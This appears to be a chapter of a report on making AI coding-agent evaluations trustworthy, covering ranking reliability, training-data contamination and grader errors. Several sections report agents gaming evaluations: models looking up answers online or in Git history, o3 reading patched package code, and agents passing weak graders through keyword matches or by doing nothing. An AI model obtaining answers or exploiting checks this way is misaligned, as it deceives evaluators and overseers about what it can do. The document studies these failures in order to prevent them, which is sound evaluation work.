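In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of these supply 29,923 of the 30,859 trials and come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection that Princeton researchers run under standard conditions. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a small set of difficult tasks picked from many benchmarks, and serve mainly as a check on one projection. The paper treats each trial as a pass or a fail and splits the variation in the log-odds of success among models, tasks, scaffolds, benchmarks and their interactions. It counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two models.

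For each of the nine main benchmarks they estimated one coefficient for ranking fixed systems and another for ranking models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Model–scaffold pairs | Systems | Models, as tested | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
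| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The coefficients range from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. The lowest, 0.148, is for Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on live websites. It corresponds to ordering a random pair of models correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the benchmark closest to the company's work, the coefficients are 0.993 for systems and 0.543 for models. A buyer can therefore put a good deal of trust in that benchmark's ranking of the tested systems, but has much weaker evidence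 for choosing a model to use in another scaffold.

The largest gain from adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, which has only 50 tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300, the gain would be 0.005. Most of the remaining error comes from how models interact with scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two randomly chosen scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research results.

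Using more varied benchmarks helps if the claim is about agentic work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over the nine benchmarks would raise the coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on one benchmark counts for less in an average over nine. They also estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a coefficient of roughly 0.71 for $8,144, which is 83% less than the full set's cost of more than $47,000. As a check, they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. This check shows only how well the cheaper ranking reproduces the full one, which may itself be wrong.

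Pooling benchmarks improves a ranking of agents by general ability, but the managers asked about bug reports. This isn't a reason for the company to add airline bookings and web errands to its evaluation. Some benchmarks are also more informative than others. Hardy and colleagues found that removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the collection's projected reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

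### How thin the evidence on scaffolds is

These estimates are based on very few scaffolds. Each of the nine benchmarks has two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. In the table, USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models and 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of the 24 models did. One or two models provide little evidence about whether changing the scaffold reorders the rest, so the estimates for these benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical assumptions Hardy and colleagues started from.

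The uncertainty is wide even where more models overlap. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the ranking there could be almost worthless for other scaffolds or moderately informative. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard is narrower, from 0.631 to 0.947, and doesn't overlap with the first. This is decent evidence that scaffolds matter more on some benchmarks than on others, but the intervals are too wide for the second decimal place of any single coefficient to be reliable.

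The formula also assumes that the scaffolds are random draws from the range that the claim covers. In the leaderboard, each benchmark typically has one general-purpose scaffold and one that specialists built for that benchmark. These probably differ more than two scaffolds that the company's engineers would seriously consider. If so, the coefficients for models are too low for the company's purposes. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds are selected artefacts and limit their conclusions to these leaderboards. They didn't run additional scaffolds to check whether the coefficients would rise as projected.

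Every coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally good, M is small and the coefficient is low, however good the evaluators' work. If their performance varies widely, M is larger and so is the coefficient. Systems with very different scaffolds vary in this way, which helps to explain the values above 0.9. Even a high coefficient doesn't guarantee that the evaluation can separate first place from second. In the pooled analysis, many models ranked next to each other had close to an even chance of being in the opposite order.

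The coefficient for absolute scores was lower than the one for rankings on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero even with more tasks. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data are too noisy to support any reliable absolute score for a model. A team making a claim about one agent's success rate has no pool of agents to rank, so it has little use for such a coefficient. It needs an interval for that success rate under the conditions named in the claim.

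### Judges as a facet

When a language model grades the answers, the judge is another facet that limits the coefficient. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments in which nine judges scored the answers of 42 chat systems from 0 to 5. Judges favoured different systems, and this interaction, like the one between models and scaffolds, doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the coefficient could not exceed 0.600 with a single judge, however many questions were used. When Anand left out three judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, the limit rose to 0.798. The limit therefore depends on which judges an evaluator would be willing to use, and published evaluations rarely state that.

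Asking judges to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each alone, helped more than adding judges and raised the limit for one judge to 0.986. But it also introduced a bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to run both orders. These figures come from systems answering chat questions and may not hold for agents.

At first, the service that relayed Anand's requests to the judges returned a stored copy of an earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. Anyone who varies a facet, including the trial, should check in the logs that it did vary.

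### Reliable and wrong

A coefficient can be near 1 even if every score is wrong in the same way. If the company's tests accept enough bad patches to raise every agent's score by 20 points, the differences between agents stay the same and so does the coefficient. Hardy and colleagues concede that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid.

Errors of this kind can do more than shift every score by the same amount. ComtradeBench's original grader checked the form of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues submitted invented records with the formatting and report in order, and these scored 0.987, the same as correct records. Correct records with a contradictory report scored 0.398 lower. Such a grader could rank agents very consistently by how well they format and report their work, regardless of whether their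 records are correct. Adding a comparison with the true records left every model tied under the original scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues also let the models make the decisions, the scores of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974.

The coefficient is still worth calculating, because a low value is reason enough to reject a claim. If a ranking of models changes with the scaffold, it doesn't support a general claim about which model is better, even with a perfect grader. A high value removes only one reason for doubt.

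Varying a facet can also expose an error that stays hidden while the facet is fixed. If the engineers add tasks from the private bug tracker to their public ones, an agent that remembers public fixes will do noticeably better on the public tasks, and the error can be measured as an interaction between agent and task source. This works only if the new condition doesn't share the fault. A second set of public tasks would probably repeat it, and a second judge that misses the same mistakes as the first would agree with it.

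The table below shows which conditions have to vary for each common claim. Conditions in the last column can stay fixed because they are a stated or assumed part of the claim.

| Claim | What must vary | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent reliably fixes these 100 known bugs." | Trials | Tasks and configuration |
| "Our agent, as configured, will fix at least 60% of customers' bugs." | Tasks, drawn from many customers' tickets | Model, scaffold, tools and budget |
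| "The new version of our agent fixes more of these customers' bugs than the old one." | Tasks, the same ones for both versions; also trials if the versions are close | Everything except the update |
| "Our agent copes with however customers describe a bug." | Wordings of the same report, as well as tasks | Configuration |
| "Model A will fix more of our bugs than model B in whatever scaffold we build." | Scaffolds and tasks | Kind of work, tools and budget |
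| "Model A is better than model B at agentic work." | Benchmarks, scaffolds and tasks | Little beyond the model versions |
| "Agent A explains its fixes better than agent B," with a language model as judge | Judges and tasks; also the order of the answers in direct comparisons | Both agents' configurations |

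## Checking whether the agent already had the answers

The company took its 100 tasks from the public history of open-source projects, so the fix for each is on the internet. The model may have learned the fix in training, because developers train models on large amounts of public code. Or the agent may find it during the run, on a web page, in the project's history, or in a file that someone left in the test environment. A pass that relies on a published fix doesn't show how the agent will do on new customer tickets.

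*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts a pass as evidence of capability only if the solution didn't depend on answers the model saw in training or the agent looked up during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, points out that an agent can look up an answer even if the task is newer than the model. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

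Running more trials corrects neither problem, because a memorised fix is stored in the model's weights, which are the same in every trial, and a leaked file is in every fresh copy of the environment. Suppose the agent can fix the login page unaided 40% of the time, but it looks up the published fix in half of its trials and always passes when it does. Its pass rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%, or 70%. More trials would not bring this closer to 40%, which is the useful figure for a new ticket. Lookups leave commands in the transcript, but a memorised fix may leave no trace.

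### Asking the model for the fix

The most direct check for memorised answers is to ask the model for the fix without showing it the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an automated version of this check. For each task in the benchmark, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples.

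All three models reproduced parts of the reference fix or the task text for some tasks. In the clearest example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only an identifier, made up of a project name and a number, and produced the bug description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. It could hardly have guessed these from the identifier.

The other two published examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 saw a line from the task description that said the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which comes close to stating the fix. It wrote the correct new condition but put it a few lines too early in the function. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but these were in the project's public code before the fix, which deleted them. The prompt had also already described what the fix changed. The quotation is good evidence that the model had seen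 the project's code, but an agent can read that code during the task anyway.

OpenAI has better evidence that memory affects scores. It considered 31 tasks almost impossible, partly because some tests require details that the task description leaves out, but GPT-5.2 solved them. One test needed an option called edit_only, which the bug report didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the option was introduced in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

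The company can use its own flawed tasks in the same way to detect whether an agent has already seen the fixes. Five of them have tests that require a file name the task doesn't mention. An agent that hasn't seen the fixes should fail nearly every trial of these five, so regular passes would suggest that it has. Someone should first check that the file name can't be guessed from the project's naming habits.

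Asking the model for a task's fix produces false alarms when the fix is easy to guess or the questions reveal it. The engineers can estimate the false alarm rate by asking about fixes published after the model was trained. Suppose the judge flags 18 of 60 older tasks (30%) and 2 of 40 newer ones (5%). The model can't have learned the newer fixes, so those 2 flags are false alarms. If the older tasks produce false alarms at the same rate, the model probably remembers the fixes for about 25% of them, or 15 tasks.

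The check also misses some contamination, because a model may benefit from having seen a fix in training that it can't recite on request. Even a perfect recitation doesn't prove that the agent needed its memory to pass. OpenAI's post gives examples but no count of affected tasks, so other evaluators can't use it to correct a SWE-bench Verified score.

### Comparing older tasks with fresh ones

Another check compares tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Of the company's 100 tasks, 60 are older than the cutoff and 40 are newer. The agent passes 80% of trials on the older tasks and 55% on the newer ones, which together give the 70% that the engineers reported.

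The variance of a task's ten-trial average was 0.165 across all the tasks. Removing the difference between the two groups leaves about 0.15 within each. The standard error of the gap is therefore

√(0.15/60 + 0.15/40) = 0.079,

or 7.9 points. The gap is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 40. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. More trials would barely narrow the interval.

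The fresh tasks may be harder. To find out, the engineers run an older model whose training ended before any of the 100 fixes came out. It passes 50% of trials on the 60 older tasks and 45% on the 40 fresh ones. It could not have learned either set of fixes, so about 5 points of the agent's gap may be due to difficulty, leaving 20 unexplained. If the two models' results vary equally across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the remaining gap is about 5 to 35 points. If the results were uncorrelated, the interval would barely include zero.

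This correction assumes that the fresh tasks are harder by the same amount for both models. A very weak older model is no use as a control, because it would score close to zero on both sets whatever their difficulty. The engineers also have to stop both models from looking up the fixes during the run.

The remaining 20 points may not come from memorised fixes. The newer model may know the older versions of these projects well, and so repair old bugs more easily without having seen the fixes. In that case the gap wouldn't be a sign of contamination, but 70% would still be an unreliable forecast for the company's private code, which the model hasn't trained on either. The fresh tasks are a better basis for the forecast. The agent's 55% on them has an interval of 43% to 67%, because there are only 40 tasks. The original estimate of 70% plus or minus 8 seemed to exceed the managers' threshold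 of 60%, but the fresh tasks don't settle whether the agent meets it.

A small gap between scores on old and fresh tasks doesn't prove that the agent had no access to the answers. The stated training cutoff may be wrong, or a fix may have circulated before its official release. If the agent looks up answers during the run, it can do so for both old and fresh tasks, which raises both scores and leaves no gap.

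### EVMbench and the problem of unequal tasks

The dispute over EVMbench shows how hard this comparison is to interpret without a control. OpenAI released the benchmark in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Its 120 flaws come from 40 earlier security audits.

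OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits of this kind, objected that most of these audits were public in 2024 and 2025, while the strongest models had training cutoffs between May and August 2025. It concluded from these dates that the models had probably seen the audit reports, but it didn't report testing whether any model could recall one. EVMbench turns off web access, which stops agents from looking up the reports but not from recalling them from training.

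In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model in their study. A release date is a safer dividing line than a stated training cutoff, because developers must collect the training data before they release the model.

Seven of the eight agent configurations were better at finding flaws in the new attacks than in the old tasks, whereas they should have done worse if memory had inflated their old scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on both sets, finding 47.5% of the old flaws and 65% of the new ones (13 of the 20 for which it had a graded result). But the agents did worse at exploiting the new flaws. The best agent scored 61.1% on the old tasks, while five agents failed all 110 attempts on the new attacks.

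The two sets contain different kinds of tasks, so the results don't show that memory had no effect on finding flaws or that it accounted for all the success in exploiting them. Each new attack involved a single serious flaw that a real attacker had already exploited, whereas an old audit often contained several flaws that perhaps nobody could have exploited. The new exploitation tasks were also stricter, because the agent got no hints and had to make a profit, while the old ones gave partial credit. Peng and colleagues' study also has no counterpart to the company's older model, because every model in it came out after most of the old audits.

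One result looks a little like memorisation, though it could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from 37.5% to 30.0% at finding flaws, while every other configuration gained at least 17 points. All of them faced the same change in difficulty, so that change can't explain the fall. But Gemini's 30.0% is only 6 out of 20, and this is one unusual result among eight.

Splitting EVMbench's original tasks by date wouldn't be enough to show whether agents already had the answers, because only about four of the 40 audits are from August 2025 or later. No configuration found either flaw in an audit from October 2025, but three audits from 2024 also had average detection rates of only 4%, so the failure on the later audit doesn't show that agents had the answers to earlier ones.

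### Rewriting the tasks

Evaluators can avoid comparing tasks of unequal difficulty by rewriting old tasks. The company's engineers could reword a bug report, rename some functions and change the values in the tests, then run the agent on both versions. Each task is compared with its own rewrite, so the result doesn't depend on whether old and fresh bugs are equally hard.

Rewriting a task can falsely suggest memorisation if the new version is less clear than the original. The engineers can check for this by rewriting the fresh tasks as well. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80% to 68% on the older tasks and from 55% to 51% on the fresh ones. The agent can't have memorised the fresh tasks, so rewriting probably accounts for about 4 points of the 12-point drop on the older tasks. The other 8 points are consistent with memory of the original wording or names.

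The more likely problem is that the agent remembers the fix, but its score stays the same when the engineers change only the wording of the bug report. Rewording the report would not have removed GPT-5.2's knowledge of the edit_only option, which came from information about a Django release, and Gemini 3 Flash didn't need the report. To interfere with this kind of memory, the engineers would have to change the code around the bug, then confirm that the bug still occurs and the tests still work.

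### Searching for marker strings

Benchmark authors often add a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, to their files so that model developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. That text may have been a web page that mentions the benchmark but has no answers, so completing the string doesn't prove that the model has seen any particular fix.

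A negative result proves even less, because the string marks copies of the benchmark, not the material it was built from. EVMbench has a canary string, but as OpenZeppelin noted, the audit reports were public long before the string was added. The company's tasks have the same weakness, because the open-source projects published their fixes without any marker. Even for marked files, the method works only if developers filter carefully. OpenAI recommends strict filtering, and password protection for any benchmark posted online.

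An agent can also use a marker to cheat during a run. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, lists searching for a task's canary string as one way an agent might retrieve a published answer.

Before running any trials, the engineers can similarly search every file in their test environment, and the project's history, for a distinctive line of the reference fix. A match may be harmless if the line appears in the project for another reason. The search may also miss a compressed copy of the fix.

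### Closing the routes during a run

Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for cheating, using a language model to flag suspicious runs and people to confirm the successful cases. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. GPT-5 solved three by finding answers or walkthroughs online, and OpenAI's o3 solved one the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two of 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair. CAISI had given agents internet access so they could install the packages they needed. Another case didn't require the internet, because someone had accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file.

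These lookups account for 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified transcripts. Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds, since their search could have missed cases. Even if the true rates were several times higher, the lookups would have little effect on an average score. But the rates are averages across several models, most of which never succeeded this way, and newer models may be better at it. GPT-5 found answers more often than o3, its predecessor in the study.

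The problem was serious enough on SWE-Bench Pro that Artificial Analysis stopped using the benchmark. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced it as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, built from code that models had not yet seen. When OpenAI questioned models about its tasks, leaks were rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the test environments contained each project's full Git history, the record of every change to its code. VentureBeat reported that this history included the reference fix, so an agent could look up the answer while working on the task.

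Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, counted how often agents tried to recover fixes from Git history. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, it reported attempts in 25% of the trials it examined for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.7, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. These figures count attempts whether or not they succeeded, and the talk didn't give the exact number of trials.

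Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026, after finding that some models had copied fixes from the repository history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points when DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8. DeepSWE also has different tasks, so the 11-point rise doesn't measure the effect of copying, although the result would be expected if rivals had been copying and GPT-5.5 had not.

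It is also unclear how much copying contributed to the rapid progress on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of this benchmark too, but because of flawed tasks rather than copying.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports scores from a setup that blocks the main ways an agent could look up the answers. It hides the original Git history and blocks five addresses belonging to GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects. In this setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% against a reported 51.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, three points below OpenAI's figure.

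The scores here show no sign of a large drop when agents can't look up the answers. But CAIS used a different scaffold for the Claude models than Anthropic did, and the developers may already have blocked some lookups in their own tests. A clean estimate would require running the same scaffold with lookups allowed and then blocked.

CAIS warns that its fixes may be incomplete. For example, blocking GitHub doesn't stop an agent from installing the latest version of a package from elsewhere and reading the corrected code, as o3 did in CAISI's tests. A list of blocked sites is never complete, because other sites copy the answers. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a stricter approach on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It installs the necessary software in advance, allows no network access, and deletes all Git history after the date of the original bug report. Epoch keeps the earlier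 history, which a developer might use to understand a bug, whereas CAIS replaces the whole history with a single entry.

These precautions are still necessary when the tasks are private. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, by Rajendhran, describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own merged code changes. Agents still recovered solutions from the Git history and the original change requests, and through GitHub's command-line tool. A company that builds tasks from its private bug tracker should expect the same unless it removes the fixes and the agent's access to them. Models could also have seen the fixes in training if the tasks come from public projects, as is the case for the 858 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Scale Labs keeps unpublished.

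### When the deployed agent will have internet access

Under the company's written claim, the agent has no internet access, so running the evaluation offline doesn't make it less realistic. If the managers decided to let the deployed agent read documentation online, an offline evaluation would underestimate how well it handles bugs that require up-to-date knowledge of a library. But reopening the network for the original tasks would give the agent access to both documentation and published fixes, and evaluators couldn't tell from the score how much each had helped.

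The 40 fresh tasks don't solve this problem, because their fixes are now online, even though the model couldn't have learned them in training. A better test uses tasks from the private bug tracker, with the fixes removed from the environment and no access to the company's own repositories. The engineers can run these tasks first with the network closed and then with it open. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 56%, the 6-point increase is a fair estimate of what online documentation contributes, because the web doesn't contain the answers.

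For public tasks, Artificial Analysis leaves the network open and reviews the runs that pass. On Terminal-Bench, an AI judge reads the full transcript of every passing attempt. The agent may install packages and read documentation, and it isn't penalised for searching for the solution if it finds nothing. The attempt scores zero if the agent obtains the reference solution or the expected output from an outside source, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words. For a benchmark of changes to open-source code, software first scans for obvious violations, such as opening the original change request. Some less clear cases, such as downloading from a copy of the project, go to a judge.

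Reviewing runs lets agents keep realistic access, but a judge may wrongly penalise an agent for reading a public file that the task requires, or fail to recognise an answer on an unfamiliar page. The rule must also distinguish pages that contain the answer from pages that help the agent work it out, which is difficult when the documentation includes an example very close to the bug.

The score depends on how the evaluators count the flagged passes. Suppose 60 of the company's 700 passes came from lookups. Scoring them as failures gives 640 out of 1,000, or 64%. This is probably too low for unaided ability, because the agent might have fixed some of those bugs without help. Leaving those trials out gives 640 out of 940, or 68%, which is probably too high if the agent searches for answers mainly when a bug is hard. To measure unaided ability, the engineers would have to rerun the affected tasks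 with the answers blocked and the documentation still available.

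## Measuring how often the grader is wrong

In 55% of trials on the 40 fresh tasks, the company's agent wrote a patch that passed the tests, but some of those patches may not have fixed the bug. In its written claim, the company counts a ticket as fixed if the patch passes the engineers' tests, which treats the tests as right by definition. A customer whose login page still accepts a blank password would not consider the bug fixed, even if the patch passed. The managers need to know how often the agent fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

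A false accept is a wrong solution that the grader scores as a pass, and a false reject is a correct solution that it scores as a failure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Twenty-four caused false rejects and two caused false accepts. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. False accepts may be more common than these counts suggest, since people investigate surprising failures more often than passes.

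### How unit tests, state checks and judges fail

Unit tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They cause false rejects when they check for something the task description doesn't specify. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a working fix with any other function name fails. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original developer fixed in the same change.

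Tests cause false accepts when they check too little. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite earlier work that found wrong patches passing on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also examined KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips on random numbers but never varies the shape or memory layout of the data. Code that would fail on other layouts passed, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

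State checks look at what the agent left behind, such as the contents of a database. They are accurate only if the expected state is specified correctly. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, tested for one kind of attack by searching the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. State checks can also go out of date. In OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, website changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

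*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes two grading errors in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one task, a customer cancels two flights and asks what the remaining ones cost. An agent made all the right changes to the database and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the grader also searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning either. The agent passed because the database was unchanged and no rule required the return.

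Judges can accept many valid answers that a fixed check would reject, but their standards may change from one grading to the next. LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of agents that choose among many software tools, uses a language model to write new criteria each time it grades a task, then has a judge apply them. Two identical attempts can therefore be graded against different criteria and receive different verdicts.

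Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the agent had an independent 69% chance of passing each task in each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. It would be smaller if some tasks were easier than others and the average stayed the same. So either the results on most tasks were largely random from run to run, or something changed between runs that affected many tasks at once, such as a tool going offline.

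These were full reruns, so the spread includes variation in the agent's work as well as in the grading. Evaluators can separate the two by saving the transcripts from one run and grading them repeatedly. This also costs much less than rerunning the agent.

Replacing the judge with a fixed rule makes the verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Experts who read the transcripts disagreed with 20% of verdicts on BFCL v4, which grades by fixed rules, and 30.5% on LiveMCPBench. Across four benchmarks, they disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts (18.5%).

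Vaghasiya and colleagues then built a benchmark that combines the two methods. State checks determine whether the agent did the work, and a judge assesses only qualities such as how well the agent communicated. The judge can't overturn a failed state check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and all 19 disagreements were false rejects. This result is promising, but it comes from the benchmark's own developers and uses different tasks, so it isn't a controlled comparison with the other four.

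### Testing the grader before trusting it

The easiest test is to run the reference solution through the grader. If it fails, the task or its environment is broken, but even if it passes, the tests may be too narrow. The reference fix for the diagram tool, for example, passes because it contains get_annotation. To catch this, someone who hasn't seen the reference fix can write their own from the bug report alone and run it through the grader.

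Next, the engineers can run an agent that does nothing. It should score zero on the company's tasks, because the tests for the login page should fail on the original code. But on τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returns empty replies scores 38%, more than the 35% that an agent built on GPT-4o had scored. Zhu and colleagues point out that 38% of these tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The grader checks that the database is unchanged, so the agent that returns empty replies passes all of them.

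The do-nothing test is part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which the same researchers published in July 2025. The checklist covers task design, grading and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the grading of seven. Their paper also includes a related test, in which an agent copies the whole database into its reply. This agent passes some tasks where the grader only searches for the right phrase.

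Tasks that always fail or always pass are worth checking. In CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, which was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach that server from their own network without attacking the website. Fixing this reduced their success rates by 10%.

### Trials that never reach the grader

The engineers should also check that the grader ran. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined results for τ-bench's airline tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Nine models had run in both a general-purpose scaffold and one written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the models scored 13 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold. A reader could easily conclude that specialised scaffolds are better at this work.

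But the grader ran only if the agent transferred the customer to a human or the simulated customer ended the conversation. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, so the grader scored only 51% of that scaffold's trials, compared with 98% of the specialised scaffold's. The harness recorded ungraded trials as failures. When Liu graded them from the saved records, without rerunning any agent, the general-purpose scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

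The corrected 43% isn't a good measure of ability either. Most of the gain came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an agent that does nothing would also pass. On tasks that require a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. Those extra passes are more convincing, because all 23 newly passing trials contained the required change.

Hardy and colleagues' reliability estimates for these tasks draw on the same leaderboard, so the problem may affect them too. Missing grades could account for part of what looks like an effect of the scaffold. Liu recommends reporting, with every score, the share of trials that reached the grader. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but they hadn't changed the published scores by early November 2026.

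Updating a grader can cause similar problems. When Liu regraded 800 saved τ²-bench airline trials with a newer version, 77 verdicts changed and two models swapped places in the ranking. For four files from another part of the benchmark, the regrading software rebuilt the environment without some of the tools, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Evaluators comparing agents therefore need to grade them all with the same version and list the verdicts that change after any update.

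### Hand-grading passes and failures

These tests find particular faults but don't measure how often the grader is wrong. To measure that, people have to grade a random sample of the agent's work. They should include failures as well as passes, and grade each one before they see the grader's verdict.

The 40 fresh tasks gave 400 trials, with 220 passes and 180 failures. Suppose the engineers pick 60 of each at random. They find that 12 of the passing patches are wrong and 3 of the failing ones are correct. Scaled up to all 400 trials, that gives:

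| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch fixes the bug | 176 | 9 | 185 |
| Patch doesn't fix the bug | 44 | 171 | 215 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

The agent fixed the bug in about 185 of 400 trials, or 46%. The false-reject rate, the share of correct patches that the grader fails, is 9/185, or about 5%. The false-accept rate, the share of wrong patches that it passes, is 44/215, or about 20%.

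The false-accept rate is easily confused with the share of passes that are wrong, which is 44/220. Both are about 20% here, but the share of passes that are wrong also depends on how good the agent is. With the same tests, an agent that fixes 10% of bugs would have a pass rate of 27.5%, and 65% of its passes would be wrong. If an agent fixes 90% of bugs, about 2% of its passes would be wrong.

Sixty passes is a small sample, so with 12 errors the 95% interval for the share of passes that are wrong is about 10% to 30%. The interval would be wider if the errors came from a few tasks with bad tests. One way to account for this is to resample whole tasks instead of single patches when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) evaluates a judge that compared reviews of scientific papers, and it resamples whole papers because reviews of the same paper aren't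 independent.

The work is slow but feasible. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that experts spent 89 hours on their 496 cases, or about 11 minutes each. At that rate, the company's 120 patches would take about 22 hours.

### What OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks

Careful reviewers miss flaws too. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts checked each task. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% and covered unrequested features in 18.8%, while another 5.1% had other flaws.

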